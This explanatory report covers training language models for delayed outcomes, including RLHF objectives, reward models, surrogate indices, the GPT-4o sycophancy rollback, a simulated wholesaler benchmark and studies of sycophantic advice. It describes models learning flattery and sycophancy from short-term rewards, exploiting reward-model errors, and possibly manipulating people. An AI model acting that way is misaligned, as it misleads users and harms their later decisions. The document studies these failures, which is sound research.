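# Training language models for delayed outcomes when only short-term rewards are observed

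## Rewards, outcomes and the delay between them

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to shape how it behaves, including whether it follows instructions, how it works through problems and how readily it agrees with users. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a person or program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores have to come quickly because training needs a great many of them. A rater can pick the better of two answers within minutes, and a program can test code in seconds.

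The results people want from a language model often appear later than the rewards used to train it. A student who uses one as a tutor may not sit the exam until months later. A shop owner who takes its advice on prices finds out over the next year whether the advice made money. Training for delayed outcomes means improving these later results when the scores available during training measure something earlier and easier to observe.

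### How a reward changes a model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat a language model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

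Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_1$ is the first token of the response, $y_2$ is the second, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it.

A reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. In a typical training step the developer's system samples several responses to one prompt, scores each, and compares each score with the average. Say four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so their advantages, the amounts by which they beat or miss it, are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The update then follows a rule that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in this general form:

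$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes response $y$ more likely, and $A$ is the advantage. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. Training repeats this update over thousands of batches or more.

That update does not depend on why a response scored well. If the 0.9 went to an answer that flattered the user, flattery becomes more likely. The usual set-up also leaves out whatever happens to the user afterwards, such as over the following month. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, one prompt and one response are a complete episode, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

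Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The full objective is then to choose $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the responses come from the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the current model's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the current model gives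 more probability to responses that were rare under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for this drift. If a response is eight times as probable under the current model as under the reference model, the log difference is about 2.1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that response is about 0.21 units of reward.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes as a "reward-tilted reference":

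$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely at the start and one scores 0.2 more, the optimal policy makes that one 1.2 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

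The usual reason for keeping the model close to the original, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy maximising only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, added a penalty at each token to limit overoptimisation, which is training against a proxy past the point where the real objective stops improving. The model may also forget abilities it already had. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta = 0$ the objective makes no reference to the original model, so nothing in it protects those abilities.

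Many developers still train without the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that got better results without it, and Lambert reports that recent training recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi models leave it out. In TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets $\beta$ to zero. Much of this work trains on rewards that a program can check, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. This reason for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward is only a prediction of what a user will think in a month.

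### Where the score comes from

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based checkers that run unit tests on code or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. No such checker exists for whether a reply to a worried parent is good, so developers train a reward model for tasks like this. A reward model is a second model whose scores serve as the reward.

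The usual training data are pairwise preferences. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Write $y^+$ for the response the rater chose and $y^-$ for the other. The standard method, which takes its name from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the rater prefers $y^+$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

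where $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ its parameters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three gives 95. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the raters' choices. A pair that the reward model has the right way round by one point adds 0.31 to that sum before averaging, while a pair it has the wrong way round by one point adds 1.31, so the pressure falls mostly on its mistakes.

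The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's reward model needed comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The method is convenient because the trained model can score new responses without a human rater.

Only differences in score affect the predicted preferences, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert notes. A score of 2 is therefore not twice as good as a score of 1, and neither score is a probability that something will happen later. With yes-or-no labels, a developer can instead use binary cross-entropy loss, which Liu and colleagues give for answers marked correct or incorrect. The model then outputs a probability. The same loss would suit a label such as "still happy with it after 30 days", but such labels are hard to get.

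### The reward and the outcome side by side

Call the short-horizon reward $r$ and the delayed outcome $Y$. The developer wants a high average $Y$ and trains for a high average $r$. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for personal advice the two can pull apart, because a rater judges a response at the end of the turn while regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up days or weeks later. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply wins each comparison and isn't wrong on its own. Repeated over weeks, it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no score for a single turn will ever register that. (The case is an illustration in an argument, not a measurement.)

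In an invented everyday example, a shopping assistant holds 100,000 conversations a week. Users immediately rate each chat thumbs up or down, which gives $r$. Thirty days later, the shop messages them to ask whether they kept the item and are happy with it. $Y$ is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Two per cent answer, so the shop gets 2,000 labels a week.

At any moment, roughly 430,000 conversations have yet to reach their thirtieth day. If the developer updates the assistant weekly, the labels arriving today come from a version about four updates old, whereas on-policy data would come from the current version. If the developer splits one week's two thousand labels evenly between two versions of the assistant, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates can reach about four percentage points, which is larger than many worthwhile improvements.

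Follow-up answers can also mislead if satisfied users are more likely to reply. Suppose 60,000 of the week's 100,000 users are happy with what they bought and 3 per cent of them reply, while only 0.5 per cent of the other 40,000 do. The shop receives 1,800 happy answers and 200 unhappy ones, so its 2,000 labels show a success rate of 90 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent. Collecting answers for another month at the same response rates would not correct this. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, and they propose using opt-in follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only once researchers have validated them.

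### Delay, credit assignment and specification

It is tempting to call all of this "the long-horizon problem". That lumps together at least three difficulties.

When an outcome is delayed, its label does not exist yet, so nobody can look up $Y$ on the third day after a purchase. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies a nearly pure case of delay in podcast recommendation, where the aim was to suggest shows that people would keep playing over two months. Each recommendation is a single choice, so it is clear which action to credit. But waiting for the full result slows learning, and an early proxy reflects the goal only imperfectly.

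Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many actions contributed to one outcome. It is distinct from delay and can be severe even when there is hardly any. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Tests can check the repair as soon as the agent finishes. But common training methods give every token in the attempt the same advantage, so a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

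The terminology makes it easy to confuse the number of steps in a task with the time until its outcome. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and don't mention elapsed time. By that definition, a one-line reply recommending a mattress is a short-horizon task, even though the buyer won't know for weeks whether the mattress suits their back. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards among the issues within credit assignment, and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) traces much of the need for credit assignment to delay. Treating delay this way is reasonable in a game or simulator, where a computer may run a thousand steps in a second, but a thirty-day delay in a customer's life can't be sped up.

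Specification is the question of which outcome should count. Even "kept it and glad of it" is hard to specify for every purchase. A user may keep a coat only because the return window has closed. Thirty days is too short to judge a mattress but longer than necessary to judge a cake. The shop also has to decide what $Y$ to record for someone whom the assistant rightly talked out of buying anything. Anderson and colleagues raise similar questions about well-being, where a developer has to decide over what period to measure it and whose interests to include. More data can't settle these choices, because they are about which outcomes are worth wanting.

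Solving one of the three problems need not solve the others. If the shop waits out the thirty days, it no longer has to deal with the delay, but a twelve-turn conversation still has only one yes or no attached to it. A perfect method of credit assignment, applied to the thumbs, would identify which turn earned the thumb up but not what happened in the following month. With a flawless definition of $Y$, the shop would still have to wait just as long to observe it. Progress on delay and credit assignment can even do harm when the specification is wrong, because a faster and more detailed signal moves the model towards the wrong target sooner. Anderson and colleagues describe delayed, hard-to-observe outcomes as a credit-assignment problem, which combines delay with credit assignment, but they clearly separate credit assignment from specification. They write that potential-based shaping, which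 adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, helps with credit assignment, "not with specification".

Each existing method addresses part of the problem. The simplest is to wait for the thirty-day answers and train on them, but those answers reflect the advice of an older version of the assistant. A surrogate index predicts the answer from early behaviour, such as a return request in the first week, and is valid only if the assistant's effect on the outcome passes through that behaviour. Other methods train a reward model while outcomes are still arriving, and must avoid counting an answer that has not come yet as a "no". For conversations with many turns, a value model predicts the final outcome from an unfinished exchange, so developers can reward each turn by how much it changed the prediction. Instead of waiting a month, developers can also have a model simulate what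 the purchase probably led to, and a judge then uses the simulation to score the original advice. Where real outcomes are too few to train on directly, developers can use them to choose among several short-term rewards. Some researchers would rather reward each action based on an overseer's approval than on any distant result, because a model scored on people's later behaviour may learn to manipulate them.

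## Evidence that immediate rewards and later outcomes diverge

The claim that short-horizon rewards harm later outcomes has two parts. Training on the reward must produce some behaviour, such as flattery, and that behaviour must leave people worse off later. Most of the evidence bears on only one part. For example, a company can find that a new reward made its model more agreeable without learning how users fared later, and psychologists can measure the effects of an agreeable model without knowing what kind of training would produce it.

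### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by 28 April had begun withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

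A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

An extra reward could do this. Suppose the invented shopping assistant trains on a quality score plus $w$ times a thumbs score, and a user hopes that a thin coat will be warm enough for winter. A frank reply scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for thumbs, and an agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.8. At $w = 0.5$ the frank reply has the higher total reward, 0.95 to 0.90. At $w = 1$ the agreeable reply does, 1.3 to 1.2, although its quality score is still lower. If the replies started out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the frank reply 1.6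 times as likely as the agreeable one at $w = 0.5$, and the agreeable reply 2.7 times as likely as the frank one at $w = 1$.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same signals as the reward. It tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the test counted thumbs ratings, it was unlikely to reveal that they were a bad reward. The users who tried this model seemed to like it, and the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user signals, and later called that the wrong decision.

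The episode is fairly good evidence, but not proof, that a short-horizon reward helped to produce the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because other developers have also had trouble with rewards built from user reactions. However, OpenAI described it as an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company published no comparison of the update with and without the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

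The episode provides very little evidence about later outcomes. OpenAI did not report whether users of the flattering version later made worse decisions. It noticed the problem within about two days, from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It promised to revise its feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure that.

### A simulated wholesaler

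In a simulation, researchers can choose the reward and also observe the final result. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular accounts. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation, with only its own notebook carried over from earlier days. It looks up sales records, compares suppliers' quotes and places orders. If a delivery to an account would fall short, the model can choose to buy the missing items locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

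Several consequences are delayed or hidden. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show the customers who would have bought something. In the harder versions of the task, a restaurant that receives too little orders less in the following weeks, and three weeks of 10 per cent shortfalls reduce its order volume by two-thirds. Emergency purchases keep the restaurant satisfied but use up cash the business needs to buy stock later. The simulator calculates profit once, after the last day. It makes deductions for stock that will spoil before anyone buys it and for the future orders of customers the model has driven away.

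Current models are weak at acting on delayed consequences. Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models, and only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The rule made $6,412 a quarter, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and a scripted expert made $10,795. The researchers also audited the models' records for 323 quarters in which shortfalls could shrink later orders. The models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of those quarters, and then protected all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 of the 69. These results can't show which part of the models' training causes this weakness.

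The more direct evidence comes from the researchers' first attempt at training. They isolated one small skill, restocking onions while allowing for sales lost to empty shelves, and scored each morning's decision on its own. Training reliably raised this score on the business it used, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The gains in score also did not carry over to other businesses.

The onion score left out costs that connect one purchase to the rest of the business. Suppliers charge a dispatch fee if an order falls below a minimum, so the cost of buying onions depends on what else is in the order. Stock ages, so a large order today affects what spoils or sells at a discount later in the week. Onions are also bought with the same cash as everything else, including the emergency purchases that keep restaurants supplied. As an invented example, suppose an extra case of onions is expected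 to earn a $30 margin, and the score counts all of it. If the case also incurs a $20 dispatch fee and $15 of it later spoils, the business loses $5.

Here a short-horizon reward rose during training while the outcome it stood for fell, a pattern the GPT-4o episode could only suggest. Experiments that score advice before and after a simulated aftermath make a similar comparison. However, Bansal and colleagues don't report how far profit fell, and the evidence comes from one skill in a simulator. Delay also explains only part of the result. A dispatch fee depends on the rest of that morning's order, so a score for the whole order could have included it without waiting. The spoilage and the missing cash would still have appeared only later.

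The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. Its prediction error on held-out actions (average loss per token) fell from 0.499 to 0.273. They then put the model in charge from day 60 in 24 saved situations. It failed before the quarter ended in 17 of them, mostly because it wrote malformed commands, and it never beat the run it was continuing. The researchers suspect the public records caused the poor results, since they kept the stronger models' many small actions but not the private reasoning that tracked what was going on. The onion training had taught the model to make bad purchases, but most of the imitation runs failed before the quality of the purchases could matter much.

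What worked better was to reward the result of the quarter. The researchers restored a saved morning between day 60 and day 85 and had a newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B, play on from it four times. A continuation scored 1 if it reached day 89 with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. With $R_i$ as the score of continuation $i$ and $\bar R$ as the average of the four, the advantage was

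$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of the four succeeds, $\bar R$ is 0.25, so the success gets +3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that morning. Half of the 16 mornings in training gave mixed results.

An earlier version rewarded profit in dollars and counted a crashed run as a loss of about $65,000. If one of four runs crashed and the other three lost, say, $20,000 each, each survivor received an advantage of +$15,000, however bad its decisions had been. On the same starting mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under the yes-or-no reward. The two recipes also computed the advantage differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Still, developers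 who wait for the real outcome must also decide how to turn it into a useful training signal.

On a held-out business, the trained model lost $4,495 a quarter and the untrained one lost $5,984. The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. Behaviour changed more clearly. The trained model switched off protection for its restaurant customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. But it kept too little stock to meet its promises cheaply, and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

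### Agreeable advice and the people who take it

Experiments on people are better suited to testing whether users like behaviour that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that on average they did so 49 per cent more often than humans. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

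The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the forum had ruled against the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disagreed with it. One also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy, measured on seven-point scales.

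| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

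People gave higher ratings to sycophantic replies and trusted their source more, although these replies made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Telling them that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply and 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

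Ratings of quality are much like the data developers use to train reward models, so the finding is a good reason to expect problems with those models. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments don't test this, because the researchers set up the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies themselves and didn't train a model on the ratings.

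The experiments also stop before any delayed outcome. Participants reported what they intended to do straight after reading or chatting, and the researchers did not follow up to see who had apologised. There was no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. Each effect is therefore a difference between endorsement and disapproval, and some of it may come from the disapproving reply. In the live chats, it is also hard to know who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the study, explains that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

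### What happened two or three weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured later outcomes as well as immediate ones. A representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions to these groups varied in how much they stressed safety and concrete action, and in whether they included personal information about the participant. A ninth, control group discussed hobbies and interests. Participants answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, immediately after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95 per cent returned.

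Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said at the follow-up that they had acted on the advice. Even for the problems participants considered most severe, the figure was 62 per cent. When the chatbot had personal information, 77.7 per cent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it did not.

The researchers combined ten standard measures into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, and its interval included zero. Rates of worsening depression and anxiety were similar across the groups, at roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

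The immediate and later measures diverge here too, but in an unexpected direction. Rewarding a model for people's mood at the end of the chat would have favoured talk about hobbies over talk about problems, although the difference between the groups had disappeared a few weeks later. Rewarding it when people followed its advice would have favoured the personal advice, which did not lead to greater well-being than the hobby chat.

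The advice may still have been useful. Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, and the control chatbot also gave advice, which 59.5 per cent of its users said they followed. People who followed advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and people who follow advice may be more ready to change. Two or three weeks may also be too short for career advice to show benefits, and general well-being is an imprecise measure of whether one piece of advice was good. Most importantly, the trial compared instructions and topics, not rewards, so it can't show whether training on immediate approval caused the lack of benefit.

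Other trials give a more mixed picture of how AI affects people over time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, with university students. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell slightly faster among those with the app, who also gained a slightly greater sense of belonging. The standardised effects were tiny (0.03 and 0.04), but they suggest that the null result for one chat with a general-purpose model may not hold for every product.

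*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) studied the effects of giving up AI for a time. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the period ended, those who had given up AI were still less lonely than the control group. Differences in participants' sense of competence and autonomy were not significant on the last day and appeared only at the follow-up, so an experiment that ended with the intervention would have missed them. The loneliness result is a problem for developers who count heavy use as a sign of success, but it concerns AI use in general and can't be attributed to any particular reward.

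### Where an immediate reward is enough

Not every task needs a thirty-day follow-up. Anderson and colleagues, who argue for training on long-term well-being, accept that immediate judgement works well when a rater can see at once whether an answer followed instructions, explained something clearly or produced working code. Someone with a document and its summary can check straight away what the summary left out or got wrong. If a user wants a function that sorts a list, a good set of tests measures most of what matters to them.

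Whether an immediate score reflects the later outcome depends on whether the evidence is available when the score is given, which can vary even within one kind of task. Tests can show that code runs today but not how hard it will be to change next year. A busy rater who doesn't open the document may choose a summary for its style alone. Even thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be useful, since OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

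The invented shopping assistant needs both immediate and delayed rewards. If a user asks whether a charger fits a certain phone, the shop can immediately check the answer against the product listing. Feedback collected thirty days later would be a worse signal, since by then the customer may be unhappy only because the cable has frayed. For a mattress, the listing can confirm the size and price, but the shop needs later feedback to judge comfort.

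## When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

Medical researchers faced this problem long before developers of language models did. A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, but a scan can show within months whether their tumours have shrunk. The trial can end early if tumour size can stand in for survival, but otherwise doctors may adopt a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer. Similarly, the invented shop could judge an update to its assistant by users' immediate ratings instead of waiting thirty days.

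### Prentice's condition

Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), proposed what he called a "rather restrictive criterion" for calling an early measure a surrogate. Testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write $W$ for the treatment (1 for the updated assistant, 0 for the old one), $S$ for the early measure, $X$ for what the shop knew about the user beforehand and $Y$ for the delayed outcome. Statisticians usually state the condition as

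$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once $S$ and $X$ are known, the treatment carries no further information about $Y$.

For the shop, among first-time buyers who gave a thumbs-up, the same share must be happy with their purchase after thirty days whether they talked to the old assistant or the new one. The same must hold for first-time buyers who gave a thumbs-down, and for every other kind of customer.

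This condition is different from accuracy. Ratings might satisfy it even if they predict individual outcomes poorly, as long as they miss by the same amount under both versions. An update that changes why people give a thumbs-up might make ratings fail the condition, even if they predicted outcomes very well under the old assistant.

### The surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the delayed outcome. Their method suits cases where no single dataset holds all the information. The new experiment records the treatment and the early measures, but its outcomes haven't arrived. An older dataset records early measures and outcomes, but not who received which treatment. From the older data the researchers estimate the surrogate index,

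$$\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

which is the average outcome among past people with the same early measures and characteristics. They then compute the index for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

If the index is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the past data and adding the results. Suppose a school reform raises maths and reading scores. Each gain is weighted by the past link between that score and graduation, so nobody has to judge which score matters more.

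The estimate equals the true effect under three assumptions. One is that treatment is unconfounded, meaning that people who got the update don't differ in relevant ways from people who didn't, apart from characteristics the analysis accounts for. Random assignment ensures this. If the shop instead gave the new assistant to its most loyal customers first, their higher ratings might reflect only their loyalty.

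The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's condition. It fails if the new assistant affects later happiness in a way the early measures don't capture, for instance by recommending a coat that falls apart in its third week.

Comparability requires that the early measures relate to the outcome in the same way in the past data as in the new experiment. If the past data come from December, when people buy gifts for others, a thumbs-up may mean something different in June. The past data must also include people with the same combinations of early measures and characteristics as the people in the experiment, or the index has to extrapolate. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work relied on comparability without stating it.

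Athey and colleagues prove that the main assumptions have no testable implications when the treatment and the outcome never appear in the same dataset, so the shop couldn't check them even with perfect records of its ratings.

### An update that raises satisfaction

In the shop's past data (all invented), 70 per cent of users who gave a thumbs-up were glad of their purchase after thirty days, compared with 30 per cent of those who gave a thumbs-down. The old assistant satisfies half its users, so half are glad later. An update raises the share of satisfied users to 70 per cent. The index then predicts that

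$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

or 58 per cent will be glad, a rise of eight points.

Now suppose that the update won those ratings by flattery. It praises whatever the user was already inclined to buy, and only 50 per cent of satisfied users are glad a month later. Dissatisfied users are as likely to be glad as before. The true figure is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

so the update made things worse by six points. On the day of the test the two cases look identical, since both show 70 per cent thumbs-up.

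The update leaves the overall share of glad users unchanged if 58.6 per cent of satisfied users are glad, because $0.7 \times 0.586 + 0.09$ is about 0.50. The shop would see the same figure if the update changed only ratings. Out of every 100 users, 20 would switch from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, and 6 of those 20 (30 per cent) would be glad, as before. The satisfied group would then contain 35 + 6 = 41 glad users out of 70. Between 58.6 and 70 per cent, the update helps, but by less than the index predicts. Below 58.6 per cent, the update must be doing harm, for example by talking people into things they regret.

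Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between the true effect $\tau$ and the effect on the index, $\bar\tau$. Without user characteristics, it is

$$\tau-\bar\tau=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(\mu_1(S)-\mu_0(S)\big)\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(\mu_{\text{new}}(S)-\mu_{\text{past}}(S)\big)\frac{\rho(S)-\rho}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average outcomes at a given early measure under the new and old versions, while $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and $\mu_{\text{past}}$ are the averages in the whole experiment and in the past data. $\rho$ is the overall share of users who got the new version, and $\rho(S)$ is that share among users with early measure $S$. The left term measures the failure of surrogacy, and the right term measures the failure of comparability. If the shop gives each version to half its users, the terms are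 −11.7 and −2.3 points. Together they make up the 14-point difference between the predicted gain of eight and the actual loss of six.

The shop can't compute those terms without outcomes, but it can work out how large an error would change its decision. Suppose comparability holds and, among users who give the same rating, the version changes the chance of being glad by at most five points. The true effect is then between 3.2 and 12.8 points. If the limit is ten points instead, the range is −1.6 to 17.6, which no longer rules out harm. The shop has to choose the limit using judgement or other experiments.

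Using several early measures instead of one can reduce bias. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as the only surrogate for purchases. In past data from informative advertisements, many people who clicked also bought the product. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone overstates its effect. Adding time spent on the website reduces the bias, since people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave. Similarly, they argue that it is harder to "teach to the test" when there are several different tests.

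### Hidden causes and the surrogate paradox

Some people are easily pleased, so they give a thumbs-up for a mediocre reply and say a month later that they like the coat. Others are hard to please both times. This difference alone would make ratings and later happiness correlate in the past data, even if the quality of advice affected neither. In the extreme case, where temperament explains the whole difference between 70 and 30 per cent, an update that wins more thumbs-up leaves the true rate at 50 per cent while the index predicts 58.

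In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of confounding extremely common. Their example is a video streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. A feature that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so an index based on viewing overstates how many of them will stay.

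Kallus and Mao show in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) that surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early measure, if something unmeasured affects both that measure and the outcome. Suppose the new assistant is better at satisfying hard-to-please users. Its satisfied users then include more of them than the old assistant's did. Comparing users who gave the two versions the same rating therefore means comparing different kinds of people, even though the shop assigned the versions at random.

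The error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves an early measure that normally goes with better outcomes. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen in streaming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80 per cent of subscribers are committed and would stay regardless, while 20 per cent are wavering. After a redesign, committed subscribers watch ten minutes more a day. Wavering subscribers watch five minutes less, and 5 per cent of them leave as a result. Average viewing rises by seven minutes a day, but the service loses 1 per cent of its subscribers.

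Hidden causes and missing measures can make an index too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If an early measure is only a noisy record of what matters, the index can understate a real benefit, as happened in a test on job training.

### Tests against real outcomes

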